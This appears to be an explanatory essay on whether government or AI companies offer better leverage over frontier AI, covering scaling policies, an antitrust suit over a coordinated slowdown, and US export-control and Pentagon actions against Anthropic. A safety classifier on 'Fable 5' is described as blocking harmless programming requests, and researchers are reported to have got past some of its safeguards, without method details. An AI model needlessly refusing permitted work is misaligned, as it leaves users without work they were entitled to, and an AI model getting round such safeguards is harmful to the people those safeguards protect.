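# Government as a source of influence over AI, independent of the companies that build it

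## Why look to government rather than to an AI company for influence?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their staff decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Outsiders who want to influence those decisions, some because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, have broadly two options. They can join or advise a company, or they can try to influence the legislatures and agencies that make rules for companies. The argument for the second option is that a government can bind every developer at once, and that nobody needs a developer's permission to influence a government.

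The short form of the argument is attractive, but it would also support false conclusions. Whether the argument holds depends on how laws bind companies, how long the laws last, and what happens to a careful company whose rivals are less careful.

### How law binds a developer

Legislatures, agencies and courts can all influence AI. Legislatures, such as the US Congress, the American state legislatures and the European Parliament, pass laws. Agencies write detailed rules, run tests, grant licences or enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, enforces American competition and consumer law. Some agencies have much weaker tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. Courts decide what the laws mean, whether an agency has exceeded its powers,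 and who wins when a private person sues a company.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it can bind a company directly. The legislature decides which companies the statute covers and what they must do, and it lets an agency, a prosecutor or sometimes an injured person take violators to court. In the United States, both houses of Congress must approve the same text, and then the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must override a veto. Undoing a statute takes either a court ruling that it is unconstitutional or another statute, which opponents have the same chances to block as opponents of the original had. State statutes are easier to undo because Congress can also displace them with a federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

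An agency rule is a regulation that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes written comments from the public, answers the significant ones and then publishes a final rule. That rule has the force of law, and a company that breaks it faces any penalties the statute provides. The agency can withdraw the rule by repeating these steps and explaining why it changed its mind. Congress can cancel a recent rule by joint resolution, and a court can set a rule aside if the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned arbitrarily. Courts have become a larger threat to agency rules since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An AI rule based on an old, general statute is therefore more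 vulnerable in court than one that Congress plainly authorised.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It does not bind private companies directly, but it can affect them through powers the agencies already hold, such as setting the terms of government contracts or demanding information under an existing statute. A court can block an order, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he has asked less of companies in his own orders of 2026. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government examines frontier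 models before release, and an order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories conceded only that it may make sense "over time" to turn those promises into law.

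### Four premises and their authors

One can set out the case for government as follows:

1. Reach: a law applies to every developer that operates in the jurisdiction, whereas a change of practice at one company applies to that company.
2. Compulsion: a government can fine a developer, order it to stop or refuse it a licence, whether or not the developer agrees.
3. Access: outsiders can influence a government without any developer's consent.
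4. Durability: the influence lasts, because a law is hard to undo.

If all four are true, the reasoning goes, the same effort does more good when spent on government. The list is a reconstruction that draws heavily on the writing of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, though neither drew so strong a conclusion.

Karnofsky (2023), in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, argued that governments could be crucial in the long run but should be cautious for now. He was fairly positive about their power to compel companies, since they could enforce strong security at the key AI companies. He also thought governments are often better than companies at protecting secrets from determined and well-resourced thieves. The case for seeking influence through government rests partly on its durability, and Karnofsky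 agreed that governments are "stickier" than companies. But he saw this as a reason for caution, because a government has a much harder time getting rid of processes and rules that no longer make sense. Since people knew very little about what the important future situations would look like, he preferred that governments keep their options open and not commit to specific regulations yet. He also worried that officials would see AI mainly as a contest with other countries and would be slow to see it as a danger to everyone. He recommended that governments prepare by hiring and educating knowledgeable staff, gathering intelligence on AI capabilities abroad, funding research on making AI systems safe, and building relationships with leading researchers before a crisis.

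Durability increases the effects of bad rules as well as good ones, and a mistaken rule that lasts ten years does ten years of harm. The fourth premise therefore supports working on government only if the people who get rules passed will mostly get good ones passed, an assumption that is seldom stated. Karnofsky made his case for waiting in February 2023, and three years of faster AI progress have weakened it, but that progress has not made legislatures quicker at correcting errors.

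Dafoe contributed most to the premise about access. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) proposed a two-stage model of how research comes to matter. First, researchers build up assets that can help people make good decisions about AI later: technical solutions, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing. Then, at some point, people make decisions with large consequences for AI. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research lies in such assets and the rest in the written answers. He thought any detailed plan for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, but that the people who had worked on one would be better prepared when the time came to decide.

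The model explains how someone who neither sits in a legislature nor works for an AI developer can still affect what both do. But it gives no reason to favour government over companies. Dafoe's list of people who may make the decisive choices includes chief executives and AI researchers as well as heads of state, generals and diplomats. An expert trusted by either ministers or a chief executive has an asset.

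The plainest statement of why reach and compulsion matter comes from a developer, Anthropic. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company set out precautions it thinks the whole industry should take, and wrote that the best way to implement them is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". The third parties would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. National regulation is one form this governance could take.

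### The case for working inside a company

Dafoe's paper also gives the main reason for looking to AI companies instead. Suppose the chief danger is a machine far more capable than any human, which may arrive soon and will emerge from rapid self-improvement at one laboratory. On that view, Dafoe wrote, the priority is to focus on the groups "most likely to incubate superintelligence" and help them have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. Someone who thinks the danger is spread across many systems, markets and armies will give more weight to governments and other existing institutions. People therefore disagree about where to work partly because they disagree about what will go wrong, and evidence about lobbying would not settle that.

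A second reason to look to a company is speed. A company can change a test procedure in a week, and its engineers know about a new capability before any official does. Practice at one company can also spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It adds that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If that is right, company influence and government influence overlap, because staff at one developer affected three binding laws by writing a voluntary policy, without lobbying for any of them in the ordinary sense.

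Both authors have since gone to work for AI developers. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, introduces Dafoe as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and according to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy. Two careers are limited evidence, but they make it hard to present either man as an advocate of government over industry, since each had thought about the matter longer than most.

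### The collective action problem

Competition is the weakness of seeking influence through a company. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months testing a model before release. If only one waits, it loses customers, investors and perhaps staff, and its rival's less tested model is on the market anyway. If the rival does wait, the developer gains by releasing first. Each does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so neither waits, even though both might have preferred that both wait. Economists call this a collective action problem. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that AI developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners".

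Anthropic goes further, claiming that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This claim needs the extra assumption that a careful company at the frontier does more good through its research and example than harm by adding to the race, which people outside Anthropic can reasonably doubt.

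Anthropic gave up its best-known promise for this reason. Its 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The February 2026 version does not include that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats the remark.

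The old promise was weaker than many people took it to be. Williams and Freund trace the promise's escape clause through successive versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that event Anthropic would have pressed the US government to regulate, so the pledge already relied on government where it was most likely to fail. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Protecting its models against theft by the most capable states moved into the second group. In exchange, the company now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months,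 a report on the risks of its models. It kept its existing safeguards in place.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it because they think an honest account of constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep. They also point out that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a motive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one. But they argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation than it has. They quote Karnofsky's answer that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

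The episode shows that a leading developer, with more public commitment to safety than most, judged a burdensome promise unsustainable without matching promises from its rivals. No pause had been shown to fail in practice, since Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its judgment may also have been biased, because a company that finds a promise burdensome has a motive to call it futile.

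A few months later, in July 2026, high-ranking staff at leading laboratories described the same pressure in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. The signatories worked at rival firms, so it is less likely that they were voicing one company's excuse.

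### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The standard remedy for a collective action problem is an agreement. If all the developers slow down together, none of them loses ground. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which competitors hold back their products, and the developers have already had some experience with that law.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" among the laboratories. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*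 (Levine, 2026) explains the theory of the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs bring a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. They argue that subscribers pay for access to models that keep improving, so if the companies agree to improve them more slowly, subscribers get less for the same price. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country.

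*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the request for a waiver as central to the plaintiffs' case. Amodei said that a waiver would be necessary. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would not wait for one, and the following day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking whether coordination is lawful proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead proves intent. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs as saying that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

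None of this has gone to trial, and Levine notes a difficulty for the claim, which is that the plaintiffs concede that any effect on the products has yet to appear. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a different case, in which consumers said that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The subscribers in *Buist* may face the same problem. Their suit is continuing for now. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, and the court had earlier set a first case conference for 23 December.

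The companies may not need a waiver for everything they want to discuss. Antitrust experts cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* say that existing doctrine leaves room for coordination against catastrophic risk, and several point to an official statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds more room for collective safety work than the debate has suggested. Sharing test methods or warnings of an attack is probably easy to defend under antitrust law. It is harder to defend an agreement on how fast to improve the product, which is what would solve the collective action problem.

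A statute that requires each developer to meet a standard before release avoids the difficulty, because each can comply without an agreement with the others. The plaintiffs in *Buist* come close to conceding this. According to Stan, their complaint stresses that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to act as they did. This suggests that an exemption or an agency order would weaken their case. Huamani adds that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. American courts generally protect joint petitions to government from antitrust liability. A voluntary accord gives much less protection, even if the president signs it. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warn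 that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The case for government is strongest here, because a government can do something for careful developers that they can't do alone and can't safely do together. *Buist* also shows how accessible the courts are. Four customers sued four of the most powerful companies in the world without needing anyone's consent. But they sued to stop a coordinated slowdown. People who want AI to go faster can use the same channels as people who want it to go more slowly, and so can the companies.

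### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a person wants to use their career to change how developers test their models, and can work either at an AI company or in government. The figures here are invented to show which quantities matter. The company does a quarter of all frontier development. The person has a 4 per cent chance of changing its practice, and the change has a 50 per cent chance of surviving competition. In government, the person has a 1 per cent chance of changing a rule that would cover 90 per cent of frontier development. The government has a 60 per cent chance of enforcing the rule, and the rule has a 70 per cent chance of lasting long enough to matter.

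Company route: 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.005

Government route: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.00378, or about 0.0038

Each product is the expected share of frontier development that ends up under the better practice. The government route covers more than three times as much of the industry but has the smaller expected share. Its share is larger only when the chance of changing the rule exceeds 0.005 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.013. Wider coverage alone is therefore not enough to favor government, because someone who can influence a company four times as easily as a government makes up for the difference.

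The result is sensitive to the inputs, and the evidence so far bears on some of them. Anthropic dropped its burdensome promise and kept its existing safeguards, which suggests that burdensome practices often do not survive competition, while less burdensome ones do. If a burdensome practice has a survival figure of 0.1, the company route yields 0.001, and a chance of about 0.003 in government is enough to beat it. Spread from company to company favors the company route. If other firms copy the practice until it covers half of frontier development, the company route yields 0.01 and the chance needed in government rises to about 0.026. Enforcement matters as much as any other input. If a weak or half-voluntary rule has an enforcement figure of 0.2, the chance needed rises to about 0.04, so the person needs as good a chance of moving the state as of moving the firm.

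The chance of changing a rule, which is the number people are most tempted to guess, should be estimated for a particular legislature and a particular rule. At the federal level in late 2026, it looked small. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, since the rules could serve as barriers against new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Karnofsky worried in 2023 that governments would think first of the race with other countries, which describes this administration rather well. States have been more willing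 to regulate. Crowell & Moring report a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. In Congress, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require risk management and independent evaluation.

The arithmetic also wrongly counts every change as an improvement. A rule based on a mistake should count as a negative, and the more widely it applies and the longer it lasts, the more harm it does.

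### Where reach ends

Coverage of 0.9 is a generous assumption. An American statute applies to developers that operate or sell in the United States, so it has little power over a company that trains its models in China and sells them elsewhere. Export controls on chips can make that company's work more expensive, but they don't regulate how it tests its models. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* responded to Amodei's proposed slowdown by saying that a global AI-safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". The remark is self-interested but correct. If the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, a law that covers nine tenths of the industry may remove much less than nine tenths of the risk. Countries would also face the same problem that the law had solved among companies.

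Open-weight models also limit what a government can control. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. A government can forbid developers in its jurisdiction to publish weights and can punish people who misuse them, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. To keep a model from spreading, it has to act before the release, so it needs to know beforehand what the model can do.

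Regulating AI takes people who can test models, and they are scarce. Karnofsky had the impression in 2023 that relatively few people in government were seriously weighing the gravest risks, and he put hiring such people near the top of his list. The shortage extends beyond government. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic defended its decision not to submit all its risk reports to outside review by arguing that no well-established organisations existed to review them. The company also admitted in its policy that it could not yet specify in any detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. An agency that must write such a test into a binding rule has less access to the models than the developer, often has fewer specialists, and will find its mistakes harder to reverse. Without specialists, it can order a developer to prove that a model is safe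 but cannot judge the proof.

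## Can a government overrule a frontier developer?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most capable models. The order came three days after the models' release, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone that same day. The department didn't need a new AI law to do this. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen the limits on its models. These two disputes are the best available evidence on whether a government can overrule a frontier developer, and they also give some support to people who would prefer that it couldn't.

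### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

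At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

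The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and federal agencies, more than a hundred of them according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter to the company about that step, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

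Anthropic made concessions in exchange. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* lists Lutnick's conditions: the company would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list is longer. It promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on hostile users. Fable 5 also now has an extra classifier that blocks more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming.

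### The legal mechanism

The Commerce Department's export powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the president to control exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The department implements these controls through regulations. Most controls appear in published lists that apply to every exporter, but the regulations also let the department write privately to one company to say that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and makers of advanced chips had received such letters years earlier. Lutnick's statement that Anthropic would no longer need a licence suggests that the June order took the same form. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since the company can apply for the licence, but it has the same effect until the department grants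 one.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. An American company may therefore need a licence to let its own foreign engineer read a file in California. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients that they might have the same problem if foreign employees used the models, or if company software passed requests to the models automatically. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

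It is doubtful that the ordinary rule extends that far. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. The department had said in guidance going back to 2009 that letting a foreign customer run calculations on an American computer was not in itself an export. The ordinary rule also exempts foreigners with permanent residence, but Anthropic's account of the letter mentions no exemption. No court examined either point, because Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order after 18 days.

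A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot challenge one simply as arbitrary. It can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. But wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so a company that thinks the department has made a mistake will usually obey and then negotiate.

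### The evidence against Fable 5

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web adds that officials may have feared a group linked to China would exploit that method, though this claim rests on anonymous sources.

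Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard but denied that this mattered much. It tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they produced the same results. The classifiers block some harmless work as a precaution, and Anthropic said the researchers had reached only work of that sort. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that opens up a whole class of dangerous abilities. The company conceded that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present and that somebody will probably find a universal bypass eventually. It then trained the extra classifier, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

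Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. Its strongest support comes from CAISI, part of the department that issued the order. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view fairly, the department either acted before its own specialists had finished their work or decided that even strong safeguards were insufficient for this model.

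The second possibility is not absurd. Anthropic's tests suggest that these results were harmless, but they are weak evidence of what the next bypass might release from a much more capable model. An official with one worrying report about a model that had been on general sale for three days had some reason to stop it first and investigate afterwards. But the form of the order fits that reason badly. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, and the order did not restrict American users' access. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

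On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly every new release if used across the industry. After the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that treats all frontier developers alike. Anthropic had an obvious interest in equal treatment, having just lost its main product for almost three weeks, but the request is still reasonable. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is one candidate for the statutory process Anthropic described.

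Some observers suspected that the government had another motive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company's publicity, writing that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you. Ball had grounds to suspect an attack, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon.

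### When the government wanted fewer limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship failed. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare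 reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Both limits were contractual promises. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model or enforce the policy by technical means. The Pentagon was therefore objecting to a supplier's conditions, which had not caused any operation to fail.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

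Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formalised the designation under two statutes.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one under each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*) and again in her summary judgment of 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty, and had misapplied the statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that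 officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Their main argument had been that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door after deployment. They later abandoned it, leaving only the argument that they could not trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but that these broader measures were "illegal and baseless".

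The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed one company's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the military buys vital AI technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

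The wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at issue in Washington, covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find a hostile motive. It held that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might train in others that stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considers authorised. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as harmless. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals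 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought that a company which openly tells the government about its limits and sticks to them is not a supply-chain risk under the statute.

The courts also disagreed about motive, and Lin was more convincing on this point. The majority saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. But the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and the government later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Officials who feared sabotage are very unlikely to have asked for more of the product. The government's case is stronger on reliability, because a military planner cannot easily depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,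 criticises Lin for giving this too little weight. Doubts about reliability are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but they are a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work, and they do not justify forbidding it in their other work.

Both rulings remain in force. Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation and the related measures by other agencies, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the panel turned a law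 against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to 3 December mentioned no decision.

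### A fast power with no fixed direction

Within four months, one administration penalised Anthropic first for placing too many limits on its models and then for having safeguards that were too weak. Both times it acted within days and relied on statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. Increasing government power over AI developers therefore increases it for whatever aims the president of the day has. Whether this helps people who want developers to be more cautious depends on how likely officials are to want the same thing, and the Pentagon dispute is a reason to think it less likely.

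The government found it easier to stop Anthropic than to direct it. It took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, but months of pressure did not make Amodei give up the two limits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects. The Pentagon had less need to find out because it could buy from other vendors, which Hegseth told Anthropic in February had never raised such concerns. One developer's refusal therefore gives the public little protection if its rivals accept the contract, and careful developers face the same collective action problem as they do over testing.

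The June order also lacked two of the advantages that people claim for government. It compelled only one developer, while rival models that could reproduce the disputed results stayed on sale, and it was short-lived. It may even have made AI use less safe if customers moved from Fable 5 to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The episode did have some effect beyond Anthropic, since *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-required preview before their wider release in July. But no statute obliges the next administration to continue such previews, and companies can't know in advance what they must show.

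Companies had more access to the government than outside groups did. The order followed a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and The Next Web says Anthropic's people spent much of June in Washington arguing their case. Outside groups had no comparable opening because the department held no public consultation and needed no vote. They turned to the courts instead. In the D.C. Circuit case, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists, civil liberties organisations, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but so far they have been on the losing side.

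### Could government control speed up a race?

A government can influence AI without running its development. Rules on testing, for example, leave development with several companies. But officials who see AI as a decisive military technology may want to direct the work themselves, and people who fear advanced AI have reason to worry about that.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it the first recommendation of its annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive domains. Congress would authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, in effect paying them to go faster, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest national priority. Garrison Lovely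 (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, objected that the commission offered hardly any evidence that China was making a comparable effort. The Trump administration also invoked the Manhattan Project when it launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme connects federal data and computers for scientific research and does not make the state a developer of AGI.

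Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a start-up should not control a technology of such military importance. He also hoped that a secure American lead would leave time to work on safety. This is a serious argument, because a single national project would end the race among American companies, which would remove the main reason to hurry if the closest competitor is another American company.

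If the closest competitor is in China, a national project may make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can gain speed by giving up safety, and includes a measure of "enmity", or how bad each team thinks another team's victory would be. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why enmity matters. Suppose a careful state has a 40 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster if it does. If it rushes, the figures become 60 per cent and 20 per cent. A victory by its rival carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster either way. The state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe victory at v.

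Careful: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 × v = 0.38 + 0.54v

Rushed: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × v = 0.48 + 0.36v

Rushing looks better to the state whenever v is below 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, even though it doubles the overall chance of disaster from 8 to 16 per cent. A government that has told its voters they are in a Manhattan Project against China will probably give v a very low value. It will also find it hard to slow down when its scientists report a problem.

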